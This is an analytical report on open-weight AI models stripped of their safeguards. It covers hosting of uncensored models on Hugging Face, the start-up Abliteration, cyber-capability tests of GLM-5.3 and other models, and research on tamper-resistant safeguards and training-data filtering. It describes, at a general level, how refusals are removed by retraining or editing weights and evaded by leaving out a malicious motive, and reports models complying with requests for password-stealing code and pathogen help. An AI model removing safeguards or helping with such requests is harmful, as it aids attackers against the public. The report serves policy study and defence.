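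The cases in the NPR report carried by WYSU are weaker evidence. Several people on the social network X said they had used altered models to make pornography. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a particular building. Nobody has confirmed that the person did this, which model they used or whether the answer was any good. The terrorism tests reported by CTC at West Point measured how models responded to a tester, so they don't show what terrorists have asked models.

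In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models stripped of their safeguards. Afterward, Representative Andy Ogles said that such software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public sites. This matters for policy because the owners of public sites can set rules.

### What Hugging Face removes

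Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks, and in October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its uploader still offers another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, whose name doesn't mention hacking. Users only have to accept some conditions to download it. The uploader claims this version refuses just 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

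Among the openly offensive models that remained, Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 whose makers say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Without an explanation from Hugging Face, a security team that wants to publish a legitimate testing model can't know what the site allows.

Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only when a user reports them, which may be part of the explanation. They recommend that the site look for these models itself. They shared their findings with Hugging Face and five smaller hosting sites, and two of the smaller sites thanked them and promised to use the results. Stokel-Walker argues that enforcement has become more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

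10a Labs offers a reason to think stricter enforcement could work. Three accounts make half of the compressed copies, so action against a few accounts would affect far more models than action against a thousand scattered makers. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says the models survive in copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many. A count would show whether removing a large distributor makes stripped models harder to find.

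Other evidence suggests that deleting the copies would have a limited effect. By July 2025, a third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of the five smaller sites. Compressing a model is routine work that another volunteer could take over. Deleting the copies would inconvenience hobbyists and small security firms as well as unskilled criminals.

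### A company that sells access

Some newer suppliers host uncensored models so that customers don't have to download them. Hosted access used to be rare. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked through a large marketplace for AI models and found one uncensored model among 529, although some companies were already selling hosted access. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that paid the maker of a popular family of uncensored models to produce one for it, then offered that model alongside mainstream ones. Volunteers made 73 compressed copies of the model. On GitHub, 77 projects used the model or the company's service, and at least one imitated WormGPT.

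Abliteration, a start-up founded in 2025 in Palo Alto, California, has built its whole business on removing safeguards from AI models. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company promises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3. The company recommends this model for offensive security, red teaming and testing AI agents. In October it added a cheaper one, based on a DeepSeek model, for what it called "product owners and defenders".

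Abliteration's business is built on removing refusals, but a spokesperson told Wright that its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company's disagreement with its critics is therefore partly about which refusals to keep.

Abliteration's website claims that its model keeps all of the original's reasoning and coding strength. That may be roughly true, but in Fafuła's experiment, two other uncensored models had become more optimistic than their originals. A customer who used Abliteration's model to predict how an unaltered GLM-5.3 would behave could therefore be misled. Such a change would matter less to a customer who wanted the model to write test attacks.

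SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, presents the argument of a company co-founder named Devon that defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". Some security companies valued uncensored models for advanced red teaming, while others preferred to retrain existing models themselves. If those existing models are open, the second group also relies on being able to change a published model.

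Unlike a download page, a host can check who its customers are. But according to SC Media, Abliteration had not yet introduced robust identity checks in September. It was working on ways to prevent violence, and it offered a moderation layer that let customers set their own limits. This layer helps a business restrain the users of a product it builds on the model, but it doesn't stop a customer who is the attacker.

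The company also promised not to keep customers' prompts or the October model's answers. Security teams that work with undisclosed flaws have good reason to want this, but it means the company can't review a customer's requests after learning of an attack. It could still screen requests as they arrive. Without identity checks, though, it would struggle to tell whether a suspicious request came from a security tester or an attacker, and anyone it turned away could open another account.

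Critics have focused on this lack of control. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who hosts a podcast about AI, predicted a "grey market" of companies offering well-known models stripped of their safeguards. The timing of the second launch also drew criticism, because it came days after researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). A cheap model with no refusals could help defenders who were hurrying to repair their sites, or attackers trying to break in first.

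According to Wright, TechCrunch found that Abliteration's AI accepted requests to write code for stealing passwords saved in a web browser and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might have a use for the password-stealing code, but it is much harder to name a customer among "product owners and defenders" who needs help growing a pathogen. A company that wanted to serve only security teams could have kept the refusal on pathogens, as it kept the ones on child abuse and self-harm.

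Abliteration is also better placed than almost anyone to show how much legitimate demand there is for models without refusals. With identity checks, it could report how many of its paying customers are security companies and ask them which jobs they could not have done with an ordinary open model. Its no-retention promise wouldn't prevent this, because the answers would come from the customers, not their logs. Neither of Wright's articles gives the number of customers, and the company's own description is so far the only evidence of who they are.

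## Tests of what stripped models add for attackers

When Abliteration's AI accepted a request to write password-stealing code, it showed only that the model would comply. The code might not have worked, and a criminal might have got the same code elsewhere. High compliance rates have the same limits. The uncensored models that Sokhansanj tested complied at least partly with 80 percent of unsafe requests, but a weak model can comply with a request for code to attack a bank and still produce a program that doesn't run.

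To estimate what a stripped model adds, a tester has to measure what it can do once it complies, then check whether people could already download something as good. Most of the public evidence is about hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack succeeded.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on security tasks in controlled environments. So its skill at hacking was at least partly deliberate.

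*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests in late September. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) in 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were about 12 and 14 percent, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

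Mythos Preview is a high standard for comparison. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and limited access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64 and 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulated misuse tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the open-weight model's dangers. Fasano and colleagues do acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders secure their systems.

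Testers with no such product to sell also found the model strong. On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

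Irregular, a security-testing company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

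In a separate part of its evaluation, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. Comparing a program with a memorized original can reveal a planted flaw, but not one that was already in the original. Tests of this kind may therefore overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do the same thing, so the problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

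### Partial progress and working attacks

Several testers have used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, so their results can be roughly compared. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each. There are up to 16 milestones per flaw, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of milestones reached.

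The open models in the table are GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (released in July) and GLM-5.3. CAISI's figures come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Z.ai's own figures come from a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen.

| Model | Weights published? | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
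|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Small differences between testers' scores mean little, since the joint evaluation scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 fits both the Japanese finding of a doubling and Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview.

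The scores are also a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, because they count unfinished attacks. Kimi K3 reached almost a third of the milestones but never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker can't do much with an exploit that only crashes a browser. So the eight-point gain from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 may have added little for criminals who wanted a finished browser attack, but the further 22-point gain to GLM-5.3 brought an open model to the level at which attacks start to work.

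GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest closed models by a wide margin. In a timed test that Z.ai reported, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 also gained much less from the extra four hours, completing 25 more tasks compared with 66 more for Mythos 5.

### Safeguards with little left to remove

These results are evidence about the effects of publishing a capable model's weights, but much weaker evidence about the effects of removing its refusals, because GLM-5.3 refused so little to begin with. Irregular tested the version that Z.ai officially released, which refused none of the tasks, so stripping it could not have reduced refusals. In the Anthropic test where the safeguards worked best, they still failed 64 percent of the time, so a copy that never refused would have complied just over one and a half times as often.

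CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help explain why a model's safeguards can matter so little. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but don't mention a victim. An attacker can therefore get the model's help by leaving out the motive. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation.

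Irregular would have got the same results even if Z.ai had made GLM-5.3's refusals impossible to remove. A developer worried about hacking would have had to either train the model to refuse more hacking tasks, which would also have blocked many defenders, or leave out some of the training that made it good at them.

Removing safeguards could still help attackers who want more than the technical work. CAISI found that publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious questions less detailed, so people who relied on them might have got worse help. Editing the weights can avoid that loss of detail. CAISI didn't test any stripped models and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

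Removing safeguards would help attackers most if the model were both highly capable and good at refusing. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. The gap between the two versions is probably large, but it doesn't measure how easily safeguards can be removed, because Anthropic keeps both sets of weights private and runs some of Fable's filters separately from the model. The open models in these tests either refused little of the hacking work or were well behind the best closed models. No model with published weights has yet matched Mythos 5's capability while having refusals that were the main barrier to attackers.

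### Four to seven months behind

Attackers who want the abilities of a closed model can wait until an open model has them. AISI measured how long that takes by comparing each open model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well.

On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. This held at every difficulty level, from beginner to expert. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

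Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI and AISI combine different tests, so the difference between their estimates does not show that the gap had widened since the summer. Anthropic's exploit results suggest a shorter lag, because GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. A model can be closer to the frontier in building exploits, which Z.ai had specifically targeted in training, than in other parts of an attack.

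AISI regards the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic's partners showed that half a year is enough to find a great many flaws, but someone then has to write each fix and persuade people to install it. A hospital that updates its systems once a year would still be exposed when the open model was released.

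The lag between open and closed models is less useful for judging the marginal risk of a developer's own release. Suppose a company is ready to release an open model that matches the closed models of six months ago. If another company is about to publish an equally good one, withholding the first would delay attackers by a few weeks at most. If nobody else is close, withholding it might keep those abilities from most attackers for months. The lag is six months in both cases. The developer needs to know how far its model is ahead of the next-best open one, which none of the estimates measures directly.

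That distance changed quickly in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model when AISI tested it, but by late July the joint evaluation had found Kimi K3 ahead, reaching step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 followed the next month. Withholding a model equal to GLM-5.2 in June would have delayed attackers by about six weeks, but no published alternative could have matched a withheld model equal to GLM-5.3.

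Lawfare published an argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should worry less about guardrails and more about tightening security. The lag supports the second claim. Delay is still useful, though, because stronger security takes time to put in place, and that work does the most good in the few months when only defenders have a capability.

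### When removal added little

Other evidence comes from developers who, before deciding whether to publish, compared helpful-only versions of their own models with the open models already available.

In 2026, Thinking Machines removed the refusals from its Inkling models and found that the altered versions gave attackers no new help with hacking or weapons. FAR.AI tested Inkling separately and also found nothing that would meaningfully increase the risk. This is largely because, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, its models are not the most capable available, so removing the refusals exposed only abilities that people could already get by downloading other models.

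The company also asked whether a model with no new abilities could make existing ones easier to use, for example by accepting images and sound or being simple to customise. This is a sensible addition, because a model that matches an older one but runs on a cheaper machine would reach more people, and test scores don't measure that.

In OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues went further in imitating an attacker. They stopped the model from refusing and also trained it to be better at dangerous work, using biology tasks with access to a web browser and hacking puzzles. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance what was available. OpenAI cited these findings in deciding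 to release gpt-oss. They are now mainly of historical interest because open models have become far better at hacking.

OpenAI's version of the method is more cautious, because an attacker with money can teach a model new skills as well as stop it refusing. A test that only removes refusals can also underestimate a model if the retraining damages it, as happened in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments. Thinking Machines' statement gives conclusions without scores, so outsiders can't check how close either Inkling model came to the best open models or whether its altered version had lost any ability. Both companies were also judging products they wanted to release, although Thinking Machines reduced this conflict of interest by inviting outside testers.

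### A baseline that moves

The ExploitBench scores can illustrate how each release may seem harmless next to the last while the total risk grows. If developers had agreed to treat a score up to ten points above the best open model's as a negligible increase, Kimi K3, at 32 percent, would have passed against GLM-5.2's 24, but GLM-5.3, at 54 percent, would have failed against Kimi K3. If other companies had first released a model scoring 42 percent and then one scoring 52, GLM-5.3 would have passed too, and attackers would have had the same model without any developer breaking the rule.

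Now that people have GLM-5.3 on their computers, a developer whose model is equally good at hacking can truthfully say that publishing it adds little for attackers. Thinking Machines made a similar argument about Inkling, pointing out that defenders already had to contend with models at or above its level. That fairly described the company's choice, but it doesn't show that the level was acceptable. Thinking Machines itself says that finding no advance on existing models is "important but not sufficient".

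Developers could reduce the problem by adding a fixed comparison, such as the best open model of a year earlier or a level of ability they consider too dangerous to publish. Used alone, a fixed comparison would eventually block the release of models no more capable than those already available. Using it alongside the moving comparison would at least show whether a series of small increases had added up to a large one.

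How much a model adds also depends on what the attacker could do without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without advanced models can already find many of the bugs those models find. An expert attacker may therefore gain mostly speed, while someone who could never have found the bug may gain a new ability. A single comparison between two models' scores can't separate these cases, and the autonomous hacking tests provide little evidence of how much a model would help a beginner.

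### Privacy, price and real networks

Two models with the same score can also differ in how useful they are to a criminal. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents that help with many tasks could transform it. A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 on private machines can keep trying for as long as the machines work, because no provider can close the account.

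This is a good objection to comparing open models only with closed ones, because a gang that wants to avoid notice may find an open model more useful than a more capable hosted one. It is a weaker objection to each new open release, because the gang already had that privacy with the previous model and gains only the ability to do more in private.

Open-weight models may also appeal to attackers because they cost less to run. AISI calculated that a full run through one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of the three, but an attacker with many poorly protected targets might prefer about 70 attempts with it to one with Claude Opus 4.5 for the same money.

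Repeated attempts matter because these models are unreliable. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten tries, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If each try has an independent one-in-ten chance, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But in a real company, the early failures might set off alarms and prompt someone to shut the attacker out. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert, and its designers built in a route that works. UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access.

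AISI adds that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't try to tune them for the tests. A patient criminal group would do that tuning. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Biology

Removing refusals could matter more in biology, where they provide more of the protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models it tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. Known jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, as they had with hacking questions. A stripped copy would presumably answer nearly all the biological questions.

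CAISI's biology test measures how readily and fully a model responds but doesn't check whether the response is correct, so it doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone. Testers can run an exploit on a spare computer to see if it works, but they can't safely try out a model's advice on a pathogen. They have to rely on written questions and experts' judgement, which makes a finding of "no added risk" less certain in biology than in hacking.

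The two studies that did remove refusals found little or no gain over existing open models, except for a possible slight increase reported by OpenAI. Both tested models that were below the frontier at the time. The tests of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic, CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute focused on hacking, so they don't show whether its gains extend to biology. A small marginal risk from Inkling is no reason to expect the same from a much stronger model, and in biology a mistake would be harder to discover before someone had acted on it.

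## Trials of safeguards that resist removal

Refusals provide more of the protection in biology than in hacking, so developers worried about biological misuse have the most to gain from safeguards that survive release. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for two different aims. One is to make refusals hard to remove. The other is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals matters less.

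Suppose someone tries to remove the safeguards from each kind of model, then asks it how to make a virus more infectious. The first kind still refuses if it works as intended, while the second may be willing to answer but gets the answer wrong.

### Hardening a finished model

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in steps of further training. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights based on a small batch of examples. A safeguard that survives more steps of harmful training takes an attacker more work to remove.

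In 2024, a few steps of retraining were enough to remove most safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates harmful retraining and adjusts the model so that the simulated attack achieves less. They reported that their safeguards held after hundreds of steps of retraining and that the models kept their useful abilities.

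Later tests were less encouraging. In a March 2026 survey of 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Part of that gap may come from the units, since one step can cover a dozen or more examples. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same research, Casper put the usual limit at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". Methods that resisted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

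In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reported that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The research had been public since February, when *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) described a standard set of tests for tamper resistance.

The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most damaging settings. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer answer properly is of little use to an attacker. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

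The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters and did not include the strongest open models of 2026. Some were base models, which had no refusals to remove. Five were experimental versions of a single Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened. Shorter trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores of up to 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer.

Of the study's five hardened versions, TAR showed the clearest improvement, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. Eight percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A developer who published the TAR version would lose more than half of the model's general-knowledge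 score, and the model would still be easy to misuse.

Defences did better against weak tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited retraining to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the examples harmful, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence cut another model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A company that retrains a model on its own records resembles this weak attacker more than a determined one, so these defences may be more useful for preventing accidents than for stopping criminals.

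All these defences focus on retraining, but attackers have other options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested three small models against kinds of tampering that need fewer resources and no retraining. One model had a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model. This resembles the proposal in CTC at West Point's article to tie refusal to the capabilities an attacker wants. The tampering substantially raised the rate of harmful answers despite the safeguards. The self-destruction presumably never starts if nobody retrains the model. The paper therefore calls resistance to harmful retraining an incomplete test, and recommends that developers also test against these other kinds of tampering before release.

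### How filtering works

The second aim has produced better results. The UK AI Security Institute considers careful selection of training data one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, along with audits that give testers full access. The institute has a stake in this judgement because its researchers worked with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford on the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

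Filtering has to happen before the main training run, because a model acquires most of its knowledge during that run and researchers have found it hard to remove later. O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, which another team had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They had a language model list key terms from these documents. Software then searched the whole training set and passed every document that contained fewer than two of the terms. This check took little computation and cleared about 92 percent of the training documents.

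A small AI classifier can then estimate how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team trained theirs on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. It should keep a hospital leaflet that names two pathogens, for example, but reject a paper on how to make one of them spread. The developer deletes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and trains a new model on the rest. The whole process added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

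The researchers used the classifier sparingly. For the main body of training text, they dropped every document that failed the first check, about 8 percent of the total. This reduced the chance of missing dangerous text but also removed many harmless documents.

### What "Deep Ignorance" found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion words and word fragments, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text for comparison. They then gave the models a public multiple-choice test on biology related to threats. A model could score 46 percent without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered text did no better than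 chance.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense, and high-school and college biology. The researchers then trained them on texts about biological threats to try to teach them the missing material. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million words and word fragments, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid another method, which tries to scramble dangerous knowledge in a finished model.

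Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when it could read the relevant summary. The rival method resisted this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

This weakens the protection most where the dangerous text is easy to find. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model can also explain a paper and combine it with others. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, in which case a model that lacks knowledge of a field would be less helpful there, even with a search engine. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody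 has tested this directly in large models.

Filtering also doesn't help with the first aim. Models trained on text without toxic or generally harmful material were not consistently harder to retrain for harm, and were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts about a pathogen appear in a small share of documents, while a model can become rude or compliant without precise knowledge, from almost any text. A developer who filters out dangerous biology should still expect users to remove the model's refusals.

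Filtering doesn't always succeed. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that one version of filtering was ineffective for that model. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily learn why one filter works and another fails.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that retraining O'Brien and colleagues' model for ten thousand steps would cost about $50 in computing. Suitable text may cost much more. The stand-in documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has measured how good the material has to be.

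Maiwald and colleagues studied data filtering in protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and scientists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The team then retrained the models on the missing sequences, most of which are public and free, and recovered nearly all of the lost ability. Retraining the largest model cost between $47 and $79.

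The cost rose with model size. If it kept rising in proportion, undoing the filtering in a model with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small protein models it is based on. Still, it suggests that filtering could deter a hobbyist from retraining a very large model, though not a government or a well-funded gang.

A newer method is meant to make safeguards even harder to remove. The March survey had suggested that defences might work better during the main training run than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of this idea in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

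The table shows how much medical text (in millions of words and word fragments) it took for each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 times |

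The growing advantage is promising, and it is the best recent evidence that tamper resistance can improve. But the amounts of retraining data are still tiny. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, retraining the largest of these models on 2.09 million words and word fragments would cost a few cents. Even after the suppressed models matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical text, they remained worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, and longer retraining didn't close that gap. Finding out whether the advantage keeps growing would require repeating the experiment on a model hundreds of times larger.

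### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Biology suits filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge is specific and appears in a fairly small set of documents. A model can learn to write emails, translate contracts or explain photosynthesis without reading about enhancing viruses.

Hacking has no such boundary. A model learns to program partly from bug reports and corrected code, and a correction often reveals the flaw it fixes. A model that can find an error to repair it has most of the skill needed to find one to exploit. Removing every document on software flaws would also make a model worse at programming, which many people download open models to do. Someone may still find a way to separate the harmful skill from the useful one.

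Filtering also controls only the text a model is trained on. Filtering GLM-5.3's earlier training text would not have removed the hacking skill it gained through practice. Biology offers no equally quick and safe way to practise, so a model depends more on what others have written. A developer worried about hacking may therefore have to decide what to let the model practise, which affects defenders too.

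### What legitimate users would lose

Neither approach hides the weights, so a researcher could still examine a model's internal activity. The approaches differ more in what people could change.

A clinic that wants to adapt a model to its own notes needs ordinary retraining to work. Tamirisa and colleagues retrained TAR models on economics and reported that the models could still learn from harmless data. Economics is an easy test because it has little in common with the biology and chemistry their safeguards covered. Retraining on a hospital's infectious-disease records would be a harder test, and closer to what people want open models for. Ordinary retraining works on filtered models, and a hospital could even use its own documents to teach them some of the missing subject.

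Safety researchers would lose more if hardening worked. An experiment like the one behind the 2024 discovery about refusal would fail on a model whose refusals resisted all attempts to turn them off. Outside testers who failed to remove a hardened model's safeguards couldn't tell whether the model was safe or whether a more skilled attacker would succeed. The developer could avoid this problem by testing a copy from before the hardening, but outsiders would need the developer's permission to use it. These problems are mostly hypothetical for now, because researchers can still get past the hardening, but the loss of general ability already affects every user of a hardened model.

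Researchers can still remove a filtered model's refusals and study the effects. Filtering can also help them, since O'Brien and colleagues published filtered and unfiltered models for others to compare. Filtering hinders people who need the missing knowledge, such as a virologist studying how an outbreak might develop.

The size of that loss is unclear. To show that their models kept their knowledge of ordinary biology, O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they wanted to remove. Those are the subjects in which a legitimate specialist would notice a loss. In Maiwald and colleagues' work on protein models, increasing model size improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins, which vaccine designers also want, but a filtered model got only about a third of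 that improvement.

Legitimate researchers can offset some of this loss by giving the filtered model relevant text, such as virology papers. An attacker can do the same, but a virologist is more likely to know which papers to choose. A narrower filter would also reduce the loss. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (about 0.1 percent of the data) had nearly two-thirds of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent). Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about narrow filters for language models, because filtering out niche scientific topics has not so far produced durable safeguards.

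A developer could also keep a fuller version of the model for trusted users. Rathi and Radford (2026), who remove individual words and fragments from training data instead of whole documents, suggest this for closed models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They found that a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch. A virologist would need the developer's permission to use the fuller version.

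Data filtering also has a political drawback. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, warns that filtering lets developers suppress chosen information. Developers who filter public datasets can also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. This suppression is harder to undo than a refusal. Someone can remove a Chinese model's refusals to write about the Cultural Revolution, but if the developer had filtered that history out of the training data, the model could write little about it. Users may also not notice what is missing, whereas a refusal shows them that a rule exists. Publishing a description of the filter would reduce this problem, but it would also show attackers what to put back.

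### A moving target

Sceptics of tamper resistance think defenders can't win. The developer has to choose a defence before release, while attackers can keep trying new methods for years. Computing also tends to get cheaper. If its price halved every year, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo today would cost $1,250 in three years. No safeguard can raise an attacker's costs above the price of training a similar model from scratch, and that price is falling too.

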